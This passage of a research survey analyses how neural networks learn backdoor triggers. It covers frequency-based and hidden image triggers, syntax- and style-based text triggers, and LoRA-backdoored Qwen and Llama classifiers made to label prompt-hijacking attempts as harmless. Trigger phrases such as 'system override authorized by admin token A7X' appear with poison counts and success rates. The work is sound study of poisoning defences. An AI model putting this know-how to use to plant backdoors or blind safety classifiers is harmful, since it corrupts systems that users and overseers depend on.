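Low frequencies have an advantage in some kinds of images. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied fabrics, tissue samples, terrain and other images in which texture matters more than shape. Networks based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components, which the researchers attribute to background features such as shading. Removing those components from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, so the networks had been underusing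 more useful high-frequency detail. On CIFAR-10, the networks used the spectrum more evenly and the gain was only 0.6%. Low-frequency components also have the largest amplitudes in most photographs, so networks may rely on them because of their amplitude, as in Hermann and colleagues' model.

### Equally strong waves, unequal learning

Amplitude cannot explain the results of Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, because they held it constant. Their images consisted of noise and one wave pattern $v$, whose sign gave the label $y$:

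$$x = \epsilon\, y\, v + \text{noise}, \qquad y \in \{-1, +1\}$$

The noise had no component along $v$, so a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly. Only the frequency of $v$ changed between datasets. Convolutional networks still needed many more training steps for some frequencies than for others. With stronger noise, most networks fitted nearly all the training images at every frequency but classified new images well at only some. Each architecture favoured different frequencies, and the order did not simply run from low to high. Removing the pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values inside the network, evened out the differences.

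In a test closer to poisoning, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues added to every CIFAR-10 training image a faint pattern that identified the image's class. They chose the patterns from a ranking of how strongly an untrained ResNet-18 was biased towards each one. A network trained with a top-ranked pattern did badly on unaltered test images, evidently because it had relied on the pattern, while one trained with a bottom-ranked pattern had almost normal accuracy. A network may therefore fail to use a pattern even when it is linearly decodable and predicts every label perfectly.

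*Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) gives theory and experiments showing that convolutional networks become most sensitive to the frequencies prevalent in their training data. In photographs, low frequencies are the most prevalent.

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, tested whether the frequencies a clean network is most sensitive to make better triggers. To find these frequencies, they added one wave at a time to the network's test images and recorded how much its error rate rose. They then trained new networks on ImageNet data with 1% of the images poisoned. A trigger at the most sensitive frequencies had an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.74%, while triggers at two random sets of frequencies had 53.91% and 56.88%. The three triggers changed the images by similar amounts, judging by their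 peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR).

The least sensitive frequencies gave erratic results. One trigger that used them changed the images about six times as much, and its ASR was 0.31% at a poison rate of 1% but 92.81% at 2%. The network poisoned at 2% had become very sensitive to the same frequencies, so training can create a sensitivity that a clean network lacks. Hammoud and Ghanem note that their random and least sensitive sets generally included low frequencies, which fits poorly with the idea that networks trained on photographs respond most to low frequencies.

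### One band at a time in vision-language models

Stronger-looking evidence for low frequencies comes from Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*. They planted backdoors in three models that describe images in words. The trigger mixed some of the wave amplitudes of another picture into the image. After training, they limited the trigger to one band of frequencies at a time and measured the ASR:

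| Model | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.4% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA | 54.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Prodhan and colleagues did not retrain the models for this test, so the test shows which part of an already learned trigger the models respond to. A model trained on the high band alone might have learned to respond to it.

The low-band trigger also changed the pixels about eight times as much as the high-band trigger, with a PSNR of 29.2 decibels compared with 47.7. This is because the trigger mixes in a second picture, which, like any photograph, has little high-frequency energy. In another test, cutting the second picture's share of the mixture from 15% to 5% reduced the change to the pixels by a little under half and lowered InstructBLIP's ASR from 84.4% to 31.6%, so a trigger eight times weaker might well fail in any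 band.

Blurring the images reduced LLaVA's attack success rate for the full trigger from 98.4% to 8.5% on one dataset. Because blur mainly removes high frequencies, this drop suggests that the model did not use only the low band.

### Retraining with equally strong triggers

A fair comparison would train a new network for each trigger, with the same number of poisoned images, the same labels and image changes of the same Euclidean size. It would poison few enough images to keep the final ASR below its maximum, and record the ASR throughout training. Two comparisons meet several of these conditions.

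Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, changed one cosine weight by the same amount at different frequencies. They poisoned 5% of the training images, changed their labels and trained a network for each frequency. The changes affected mainly colour rather than brightness. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Wave pattern | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
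|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 84.2% | 81.5% |
| (4, 4) | 70.9% | 44.7% |
| (8, 8) | 13.7% | 77.1% |
| (12, 12) | 90.4% | 96.7% |
| (20, 20) | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| (28, 28) | 99.9% | 98.7% |

High-frequency triggers had higher attack success rates (ASR) on both datasets, but the ASR did not rise steadily with frequency. The least successful pattern was (8, 8) on CIFAR-10 and (4, 4) on traffic signs. Above the middle of the frequency range, the ASRs were too close to 100% to differ much.

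The difference became clear with clean-label poisoning. For this test, Wang, Yao and colleagues made the trigger stronger and, before adding it, disturbed the images to weaken their real features. At the same PSNR, the middle-frequency pattern (15, 15) had an ASR of 53.3%, and the finest pattern, (31, 31), had an ASR of 94.9%.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, made a similar comparison with only 20 clean-label images in CIFAR-10. Five of their patterns changed every pixel by up to 10 steps out of 255, with the same pattern in all three colour channels. Averaged over five runs, the results were:

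| Pattern | ASR |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.0% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.4% |
| Checkerboard of two-by-two blocks | 33.9% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4.2% |

The comparison between the two checkerboards is especially useful because they are equally strong and take about the same number of bits to describe, but the finer one has twice the image frequency in each direction. The coarser one has about the same frequency as pattern (15, 15) and loses to the finest pattern in much the same way.

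The random pixels are harder to interpret because they spread their energy over all frequencies and also take far more bits to describe. In Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri's experiments on rare patterns, networks responded to random noise after one to three examples, but that noise moved an image about ten times as far.

These comparisons concern final ASR, and networks may not learn fine patterns any faster. Yang, Huang and colleagues applied Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that flags training images with unusually low loss early in training. The loss on the checkerboard images was about the same as on clean images, or higher. This is weak evidence that the network learned the checkerboard late, because the loss on a correctly labelled image also depends on how well the network recognises the image's real features.

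### Why fine patterns stand out and how images lose them

*Checkerboard* attributes the advantage to how little natural images vary at high frequencies. The solvable models of poisoning likewise predict that triggers along low-variance directions need less strength. If energy falls as $1/f^2$, a wave with 16 times the frequency has $1/256$ of the energy in clean images, and so $1/16$ of the standard deviation. In Seddik and Seddik's model, a trigger at the higher frequency would need only $1/16$ of the strength.

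The same attack worked on every triggered image in a dataset of aligned faces with only 20 poisoned images. On 100 ImageNet classes, its ASR was 83.8%, even with 520 poisoned images and a larger change to each pixel. Yang, Huang and colleagues suggest that the checkerboard stands out more against the smooth backgrounds of the face photographs, though the two datasets also differ in size, resolution and number of classes.

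Low variance alone does not make a pattern an effective trigger. Yang, Huang and colleagues also measured how CIFAR-10 images vary and searched for the pattern that would stand out most from that variation. When the three colour channels could differ, the pattern they found had an ASR of 10.2%. When the channels had to match, the pattern looked like an irregular checkerboard and had an ASR of 93.5%. Colour cannot be the obstacle, since Wang, Yao and colleagues' triggers mainly changed colour, so the pattern must also be easy for the network to extract. Architecture also matters. With 20 poisoned images, the fine checkerboard had an ASR of 35.8% on a small vision transformer trained from scratch, compared with 95.7% on ResNet-18.

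Fine patterns are also the easiest to lose. Blurring reduced the checkerboard's ASR to nearly 0% on CIFAR-10 at the stronger settings. JPEG compression, which stores high-frequency weights coarsely or drops them, had the same effect on Hammoud and Ghanem's trigger. Resizing can be just as destructive, because when an image is halved by averaging each two-by-two block, the two brighter and two darker pixels of a checkerboard cancel exactly.

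A fine checkerboard can survive pooling inside a network because filters and ReLU units usually come first. A filter that responds to the checkerboard produces an output that alternates between positive and negative values. The ReLU units set the negative values to zero, which leaves a positive average that pooling preserves. Resizing the image before it reaches the network can erase the checkerboard before any filter responds to it, so the same trigger can be easy or impossible to learn depending on how the images were prepared.

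## What it costs to hide a trigger

Networks can learn a faint checkerboard trigger from only a few correctly labelled images, but many other hidden triggers need more poisoned examples than a plain patch does. How many more depends partly on what the attacker wants to hide, because "stealth" has several meanings.

### Four kinds of stealth

An attacker who wants people to overlook a trigger usually makes it small or faint. This lowers the trigger's amplitude, which slows learning in most of the theories and in the experiments with patches.

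An attacker who instead wants to leave few traces in the dataset poisons fewer examples, so the trigger contributes less to each training step. Seddik and Seddik use "stealthier" to mean poisoning fewer examples. In their model, a rarer trigger has to be stronger, which makes it more visible in the image.

When an image contradicts its label, only the trigger explains the label. Clean-label attacks, which use correct-looking labels, lose this advantage, and their triggers can also be easier to see. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured ten attacks on four image datasets and found that clean-label attacks tended to change the image more. On CIFAR-10, the trigger in *Narcissus* moved a test image a Euclidean distance of 10.0, compared with 2.8 for a BadNets patch. Conversely, attacks with invisible triggers usually have to change the labels, according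 to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

Finally, an attacker may try to stop triggered images from forming a separate cluster in the network's internal representation, where a defender could find them. The Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend attacks do this by leaving the correct label on some triggered images and varying the trigger during training. Premise 1 of the shortcut explanation, that the trigger perfectly predicts the attacker's label, then no longer holds, and the network has to learn several variants of the trigger. With 5% of the images poisoned, Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 20% to 67% for Adap-Patch, depending on the dataset, and nearly 100% for an ordinary patch. Adap-Blend ranged from 54% to 96%, while an ordinary blended trigger reached about 99% or more.

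Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10 was an exception. At a poison rate of 0.3%, its ASR was 92%, much higher than at 5%, and its triggered images hardly formed a cluster. A network can therefore learn a trigger without clearly separating triggered images from the rest. But the attack was unreliable, since its ASR at the low rate was at most 3% on the other three datasets.

A missing cluster may also mean that there is no backdoor to find. Tajalli and colleagues compared 76 backdoored networks, 15 of which had an attack success rate below 60%, and they caution against counting a failed attack as a stealthy one.

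### A blend, a warp and a hidden string

Three well-known triggers for images try to be less conspicuous than a patch, and a network has to detect each of them differently.

A blended trigger mixes a second picture into the image, like a faint double exposure. If $v$ is the second picture and $a$ its share, the result is

$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,v$$

A blended trigger blends the same picture into every poisoned image, so a weighted sum of the pixels can detect it. The picture is faint at any one pixel but covers all of them. On CIFAR-10, the blended trigger that Tajalli and colleagues used moved an image a distance of 4.9, farther than the patch did, but its largest change to a single colour value was about a fifth of the full range, against four fifths for the patch. Wu and colleagues class such a trigger as invisible in *BackdoorBench*, while Xu, Liu and colleagues call it non-stealthy.

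WaNet bends the image slightly, as if someone had printed it on a rubber sheet and stretched the sheet. If $d(p)$ is the small shift at position $p$, then

$$x'(p) = x(p+d(p)) \approx x(p) + d(p)\cdot\nabla x(p)$$

where $\nabla x(p)$ is the rate at which the image changes around that position. In a patch of plain sky the shift changes nothing. At an edge it brightens or darkens the pixel depending on which side is lighter, and over many photographs these changes largely cancel. A fixed weighted sum of pixels is therefore a poor detector of the warp, although the bending field is smooth and the same for every image. The warp also changes the image less, moving it a distance of only 1.4 on CIFAR-10.

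The sample-specific attack SSBA uses a separate neural network, an encoder, to hide a string of text in each image as a slight perturbation that differs from image to image. Because the same encoder produces all the perturbations, they may share features that another network can detect. If they had nothing in common, learning them would be no easier than memorising the poisoned images one by one.

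### Success at the same poison rate

Abad and colleagues tested WaNet and SSBA on the same pretrained, mostly frozen networks they had used for patches. At a poison rate of 2%, the highest attack success rate was 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet, compared with 99% for a patch. At 0.5%, the highest rate was 50% for SSBA and 12% for WaNet.

These results are partly due to the frozen features. A slight bend does not change what a photograph shows, so features learned from ordinary photographs may barely respond to it. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and got a much higher attack success rate for WaNet. The first row of the table gives attack success rates from Abad and colleagues, the second from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest from Tajalli and colleagues. A dash means the paper did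 not report that combination.

| Network and dataset | Poison rate | Patch | Blended | WaNet | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly frozen networks, best result | 2% | 99% | – | 59% | 90% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.8% | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 99.8% | 88.6% | 91.7% | – |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.3% | 94.0% | 84.2% | 87.9% | – |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 61.0% | – |
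| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 100% | 99.0% | 22.1% | – |

The patch had the highest ASR in every row, so hiding the trigger did lower ASR. But how much the trigger changes the image does not fully explain the drop. On CIFAR-100, WaNet had a slightly higher ASR than the blended trigger, although it changed the image only a third as much.

Architecture made the largest difference. On the vision transformer, the warp mostly failed at a poisoning rate where the patch and the blended trigger worked almost every time. Wu and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern among convolutional networks. Blended triggers worked about equally well across architectures, but WaNet and SSBA were generally less effective on a VGG network than on networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

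### Noise examples and control of training

For blended triggers and SSBA, the attacker only has to change the data. *BackdoorBench* lists WaNet among the attacks in which the attacker also controls training. WaNet's standard recipe, as Abad and colleagues describe it, warps 10% of the images and gives them the attacker's label. It then applies noisy versions of the warp to another 20%, which keep their correct labels.

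The extra noise examples evidently teach the network to respond to one particular warp. Zhang and colleagues' results don't show that the warp itself is hard to learn, since it reached an ASR of 94.8% at a 1% poison rate without those examples. In a separate test, they added noisy triggers with correct labels, and the exact warp then had an ASR of over 99%, compared with less than 1% for the noisy ones. The exact rule is more complicated than the one a network would otherwise learn, as it was for the prompt fragments in Xie and colleagues' experiments with text.

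The poison rates that researchers choose are better evidence of difficulty. *BaDExpert* (2023), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, used 2% for SSBA to get a reliably high ASR and the recommended 5% for WaNet, plus 10% noise examples. For a clean-label attack with a patch in each corner, 0.3% was enough. Tajalli and colleagues used two poison rates for each attack on CIFAR-10, and the lower rate was 0.3% for a patch but 2% for WaNet.

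WaNet can also reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at a poison rate of 5%, Tajalli and colleagues measured 66.8% with WaNet, compared with 73.3% for an unpoisoned network and 72.9% for one with a patch backdoor. Accuracy hardly changed in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which left out the noise examples, so those examples may cause the loss.

### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang and colleagues try to explain why networks keep backdoors and why defences remove some more easily than others. They treat training as two tasks in sequence, with the network learning the backdoor in the first few epochs and the clean task afterwards. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights once the network has learned the backdoor, and $\theta_c$ the weights once it has also learned the clean task. If the weights change only a little in between, the output for a triggered image $x_b$ changes by about

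$$f(x_b,\theta_c) - f(x_b,\theta_b) \approx \nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b)$$

Orthogonality means that this product is zero. Training on the clean task then moves the weights at right angles to the direction that affects the backdoor, so the backdoor doesn't change.

To test the two-stage account, the researchers trained a network for 10 epochs on data with a BadNets patch, then for 100 epochs on clean images alone. The attack success rate was still 100% at the end. This supports the claim that networks learn triggers "firmly", at least when the trigger is a patch.

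Their orthogonality score is the angle between two average gradients, $g_b$ for a batch of triggered images and $g_c$ for a batch of clean ones:

$$\text{angle} = \arccos\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

A right angle would be 90°, but they count about 70° as orthogonal for a deep network.

Linearity is measured on the neurons that carry the backdoor. The researchers selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most on triggered images, added random noise to this subnetwork's inputs, and fitted a line relating the changes in each layer's input to the changes in its output. The score is the fit's $R^2$, which is 1 if the relationship is perfectly linear. A backdoor could score high even if its trigger isn't linearly decodable from the pixels, because the network could use nonlinear functions to detect a warp and still pass the result on linearly.

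The table gives some CIFAR-10 scores after 100 epochs, and the ASR after 10 epochs. The LIRA attack learns a faint trigger together with the model, and the composite attack uses a combination of ordinary features as its trigger.

| Attack | Linearity | Angle | ASR after 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.99 | 79° | 100% |
| Blended | 1.00 | 73° | 100% |
| SSBA | 1.00 | 70° | 97% |
| LIRA | 1.00 | 73° | 99% |
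| WaNet | 0.82 | 65° | 95% |
| Composite | 0.68 | 43° | 93% |

SSBA's perturbations look different in every image, but the network evidently learned something they have in common. It responded to them as linearly as it did to a blended picture.

Networks learned the less linear backdoors at most slightly more slowly than the others. Of the 13 attacks for which Zhang and colleagues report scores, seven ended with a linearity above 0.9. After 10 epochs, these seven had an average ASR of 99%, compared with 95% for the other six. Clean accuracy at that point was still only 68% to 82%, so the networks learned even the less linear backdoors early. Ten epochs is late for this comparison, because a trigger learned in one epoch would look the same as one learned in eight. The attacks also differed in more than their triggers, because each used its original settings.

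WaNet's low linearity score comes largely from its training recipe, which includes noise examples that make the network learn a more exact rule. Without noise examples, the warp's linearity was 0.93 to 0.95. With them, it fell from 0.89 to 0.82 as their share rose from 10% to 50%.

Orthogonality does not seem necessary for a backdoor to last. The composite attack's angle was only 43°, but its ASR was 94% at the end of training, slightly higher than after 10 epochs.

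Zhang and colleagues also argue that a less linear backdoor is harder to detect, since many detectors rely on finding a flat boundary between triggered and clean examples. They trained a classifier to recognise backdoored networks from their weights, using 30 clean and 30 backdoored networks for each attack. It scored 1.00 for patches, 0.84 for blended triggers and 0.62 for WaNet, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Blended triggers were harder to detect than patches even though their linearity was just as high, so linearity can't be the only factor.

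Linearity was also only loosely linked to detection when the researchers tested four methods for finding poisoned training images. On CIFAR-10, all four missed every image from a reflection-based attack with a linearity of 0.88. But the same methods found 80–100% of the images from SIG, an attack that overlays faint stripes and had a lower linearity of 0.77.

### Faint in the image, strong in the network

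Hiding a trigger from people can make it more conspicuous inside the network. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that an invisible trigger changes the pixels so little that the network must use more influential features to respond to it. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* supports only half of this idea. Its linear classifiers needed little weight to detect a very strong trigger, but they also put little weight on a very weak one.

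Tajalli and colleagues measured how much each trigger changed the activity of a network's last convolutional layer. At a poison rate of 5%, WaNet caused a larger change than the patch or the blended trigger on all four datasets, although it changed the image least on three of them. On CIFAR-10, the largest change in any channel was 10.7 for WaNet, 3.9 for the patch and 3.1 for the blended trigger. The difference in training recipes could contribute to WaNet's larger effect.

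Across all 76 networks, triggers that changed the image less tended to leave larger traces in the weights and channels, but the correlation was weak, averaging −0.28 within each dataset. The size of the image change had almost no correlation (−0.09) with how clearly triggered images separated from clean ones. Making a trigger fainter therefore does not reliably make it more conspicuous inside the network.

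A strong internal response does not make a backdoor durable either. When Abad and colleagues trained their backdoored networks for another tenth of the original number of epochs, the ASR of WaNet and SSBA fell sharply, even though they removed no neurons. Wu and colleagues found that small changes to the weights of networks with these two backdoors could steeply increase the loss on triggered images, which may explain the drop. However, the loss also rose steeply for the BadNets patch, which survived 100 epochs of clean training in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

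### Faint triggers that networks learn quickly

Making a given pattern fainter usually makes it harder to learn. In *BackdoorBench*, the attack success rate of a clean-label patch dropped significantly when its amplitude fell below a fifth of the maximum. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image, had a higher success rate when it removed more of them.

Faint triggers that researchers optimise against a model are the main exception. A trained network responds far more strongly to some small changes than to others. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if the network's response were linear, a change along its most sensitive direction would move the output about 55 times (roughly the square root of 3,072) as far as a typical change of the same size. A trigger that uses such directions can strongly affect the output while remaining faint to a person.

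There is some evidence that networks also learn these triggers quickly. Zeng and colleagues' optimised smooth trigger worked within one epoch, and LIRA's reached an ASR of 99% within 10 epochs, when the network's clean accuracy was 76%. But the attacker controls training in LIRA, so its speed may not come from the trigger alone. An optimised trigger may also partly work on an unpoisoned network, and if so, some of its early success is not due to learning.

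Results are more mixed for Grond, an attack by Xu, Liu and colleagues that adds a faint optimised perturbation to images and keeps their correct labels. According to Tajalli and colleagues, it moved a CIFAR-10 image about as far from the original as WaNet did (1.6 against 1.4) and changed no colour value by more than about 3.5% of the range. With 0.3% of the images poisoned, its ASR was 77% on CIFAR-10 but 44% on CIFAR-100 and 2% on Imagenette. At a higher poisoning rate, it reached 100% on the vision transformer where WaNet had failed. Grond also adjusts the weights during training to make the backdoor harder to detect in them, which may have raised or lowered its ASR.

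An attacker can use a white square as a trigger without extra training or knowledge of the whole dataset. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that methods for producing effective invisible triggers can require knowledge of the whole dataset and a great deal of extra training.

Making a trigger more visible does not always make it more effective. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) put a red square in the corner of video frames used to train a model that copies a driver's actions. The effect stopped growing once the square reached about five by five pixels. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025), optimised triggers had an attack success rate above 90% whether or not the settings used left obvious artefacts in the images.

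Hiding a trigger from people makes it harder for a network to learn only to the extent that people and networks are sensitive to the same changes. Lower contrast makes a trigger harder for both to detect, but a different pattern, such as a fine checkerboard or an optimised perturbation, can be hard for a person to see and still easy for a network to use.

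## Triggers made of syntax, style or meaning

Two texts can share a sentence structure, a writing style or a topic without having a word in common. A trigger made from one of these has no fixed form, whereas a white square, a checkerboard or a rare word looks much the same wherever an attacker puts it. Triggers without a fixed form are useful for testing the shortcut explanation. If networks learn triggers because the patterns are simple, these should take more training steps or more poisoned examples to learn than a rare word.

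### Reviews that open with a clause

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger. The researchers used a program that rewrites sentences to fit grammatical templates, and from its 20 usual templates they chose the one rarest in the data they meant to poison: a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a predicate. The program turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". They discarded rewrites with repeated words or very unnatural wording and gave the rest the attacker's label.

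They poisoned film reviews (SST-2), messages labelled offensive or inoffensive (OLID) and news articles (AG News). They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. In a third setting they trained the poisoned BERT again on clean data. These are the attack success rates on two of the datasets, next to those for inserted rare words and for an inserted fixed sentence:

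| Dataset | Model | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | LSTM | 94.1% | 98.8% | 93.1% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |
| SST-2 | BERT, retrained on clean data | 99.9% | 99.7% | 91.5% |
| AG News | LSTM | 96.0% | 100% | 98.5% |
| AG News | BERT | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| AG News | BERT, retrained on clean data | 94.2% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

On OLID, every trigger had an ASR above 98% with every model.

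The structure works nearly as well as inserted words, but the poison rate was 20%, or 30% for the models that later trained on clean data. That means about 1,400 poisoned reviews in SST-2 and at least 21,600 poisoned articles in AG News. Qi and colleagues picked these rates to make the ASR as high as possible while keeping the loss of clean accuracy under two points, and did not look for the lowest rate that works. They trained for three epochs and report the ASR at the end. Their main results therefore give little evidence about whether a structure takes longer to learn than a word or needs more examples. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses the same template and poisons 10% of the texts outside the target class.

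Some results hint that syntactic structure is harder to learn than words. It did worst as a trigger on SST-2, the smallest dataset, and Qi and colleagues suspect that a model needs more data to learn an abstract feature. But it did very well on OLID, which is less than twice as large. Another hint is that *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes attacks based on syntax and style as less effective than those based on words.

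### Reviews in the style of the Bible

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, did the same with writing style. Their program paraphrases a sentence into neutral wording and then rewrites it in one of five styles: the Bible, Shakespeare, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. With the Bible style as the trigger, the ASR was between 90% and 98% on three language models and three datasets, while triggers made of inserted words or sentences reached at least 99.6%.

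The researchers also trained the model to identify the poisoned examples, which an attacker who can only alter data could not do. This second objective raised the style trigger's ASR against BERT on SST-2 from 92.2% to 94.7%. With rare words as the trigger, the ASR was 100% with or without it. The researchers take this as a sign that style is more abstract and so harder for a model to remember. That agrees with the shortcut explanation, although the gap is small and they compare only final success rates.

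An ASR for a style also needs a baseline, because rewriting a review can change what it says. In a separate experiment with unpoisoned models, the same researchers rewrote each review in different styles, up to 50 times, until BERT misclassified it. This worked for 91% of the SST-2 reviews. People judged 200 of the successful rewrites and found that only about half kept their original sentiment. If a rewrite makes a negative review sound positive, a model that answers "positive" is correct. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also warns that style transfer may change a sentence's true label. The 91% overstates the problem for backdoors, because each test review there is rewritten only once, but some of the ASR for style probably doesn't come from a learned trigger.

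### Telltale words

Programs that rewrite text tend to repeat certain words, and a network may learn those words instead of the grammar or the style. All seven rewritten reviews printed in *Hidden Killer* begin with "when", "as", "that", "because" or "if", so a network could recognise all seven by checking the first word against a list of five. Of the four Bible-style reviews printed in *Mind the Style of Text!*, one contains "lord" and another "thereof", but the other two have no obviously biblical words.

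Another result from *Hidden Killer* suggests that the structure was not the only cue. The researchers tried six templates as triggers for BERT on SST-2 and found that rarer structures worked better. The ASR was 96.9% for the rarest template, which appeared in about one in 10,000 clean reviews, and 88.9% for the most common (a plain subject and predicate), which appeared in 32%. They attribute the difference to overlap between poisoned and ordinary reviews. In the terms used for image triggers, a common structure predicts the target label less well.

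But 88.9% is surprisingly high for such a weak predictor. At a poison rate of 20%, SST-2 has 1,384 poisoned reviews with the common structure, all labelled positive, and about 1,780 clean ones. If half of the clean ones are positive, the structure predicts "positive" only about 72% of the time. A model that predicted "positive" for every review with this structure would misclassify the negative half of the clean ones and lose around 15 points of clean accuracy. But clean accuracy was less than 4 points lower than with the rarest template. BERT could evidently distinguish most rewritten reviews from ordinary reviews with the same structure, so it must have been using something else, such as the program's choice of words or the way rewriting blurs the sentiment.

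A proper test would keep the structure and remove the telltale words. Neither study does this, but two experiments that Qi and colleagues designed as defences come close. In one, they translated the test reviews into Chinese and back before giving them to BERT. This reduced the ASR for rare words from 100% to 50%, but the ASR for the structure only from 98.2% to 91.6%. The model therefore did not depend on exact wording. But translation would usually preserve an opening "when" or "if", so the model could still have relied on those words.

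The other experiment used the rewriting program to turn the test reviews into plain sentences with a subject and predicate. This removed the subordinate clause and its opening word but kept the other patterns the program introduces. The ASR for the structure fell to 62%, so the backdoor depended on the clause or the opening word, but we can't tell which from this experiment. Not all of the remaining 62% is due to the backdoor, because the same rewriting lowered the model's clean accuracy by more than 11 points.

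The missing control would add correctly labelled reviews of both classes to the training data. Some would open with "when" or "because" but lack the trigger's structure, and others would go through the same program with different templates, so that only the structure would predict the attacker's label. Xie and colleagues used this kind of control with their prompts, and the complete trigger then worked much less well at low poison rates. If sentence structures behave the same way, their high attack success rates depend a good deal on easier cues.

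Some triggers don't use fixed words. In *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021), the trigger is a combination of word substitutions made throughout a text, and the attack success rate was nearly 100%. But the attack learns which substitutions to make, much as the optimised image triggers are learned, so its success does not show that a model would readily learn an arbitrary combination.

### How much of a phrase a model learns

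With an inserted phrase, researchers can change one word at a time and see which parts the model responds to. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* did this with Qwen, an openly available language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, and it made the model label any prompt harmless. The clean training set had 546 prompts. The table gives the ASR for the exact trigger and for related phrases that were not in the training data, at four poison counts:

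| Phrase in front of the prompt | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| A different RFC with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Another standard with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

With 25 or more poisoned examples, the model learned to respond to little more than "RFC" and a number, rather than the full eight-token phrase. It did not learn the broader idea of citing a technical standard, which would have fitted the poisoned examples equally well. This is expected if training picks out the simplest sufficient cue. Shah and colleagues found the same kind of preference when several features predicted the label perfectly.

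At lower poison counts, the exact phrase worked much better than other RFC citations. The paper suggests that the model first memorises the phrase and later compresses it. Alternatively, "RFC" may have produced most of the effect all along. When the backdoor is weak, it may take the whole phrase to push the output past the decision threshold, whereas "RFC" is enough when the backdoor is stronger. Each column comes from separately trained models, so the table does not show what happens during a single training run.

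The paper repeated the experiment with a phrase about twice as long, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With 25 poisoned examples, its ASR averaged 79% over three runs and ranged from 67% to 90%. In one run the exact phrase had an ASR of 82%. Changing "authorized" to "approved", or the last letter of the code to Z, lowered it to 78%, while writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. RFC citations and all other categories of unrelated phrases had almost no effect on these models. The model seems to have learned a combination of several words.

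According to the paper, this may be because the second phrase has no single rare word for the model to rely on. But the phrase contains a rare code, "A7X". Changing only its last letter leaves "A7" in place, so the test does not rule out that the model relied partly on the code. The phrases also differ in length, and one sounds like a citation while the other sounds like an attempt to bypass security. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 100% and 79%.

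A third experiment used the original RFC phrase on Llama, a model from a different family with about 1 billion parameters, and its results are harder to reconcile with the idea of a rare anchor. Two of three runs produced a strong backdoor, and both backdoors relied on "per". Phrases that began with lowercase "per" had an average ASR of about 90%, while the rest averaged below 10%. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked at least 85% of the time, because Llama splits "perfunctory" into pieces and the first is "per". The original trigger in capitals had an ASR of 8% or less.

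Both models trained on the same poisoned examples, in which "per" and "RFC" predicted the label equally well. One model learned "RFC", a rare technical term, and the other learned "per", one of the most common words in English. Neither predictivity nor word length can explain the difference. The paper offers several guesses, such as how each model divides text into tokens and which words were frequent in its earlier training, but does not test them.

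Models do not always reduce a trigger phrase to one word. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned three language models on tasks such as judging film reviews. They poisoned 150 examples, a rate of 3%, by inserting the name "James Bond" and changing the label. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the full name had an ASR of 87%, compared with 43% for "James" alone, 41% for "Bond" alone and a base rate of about 20%.

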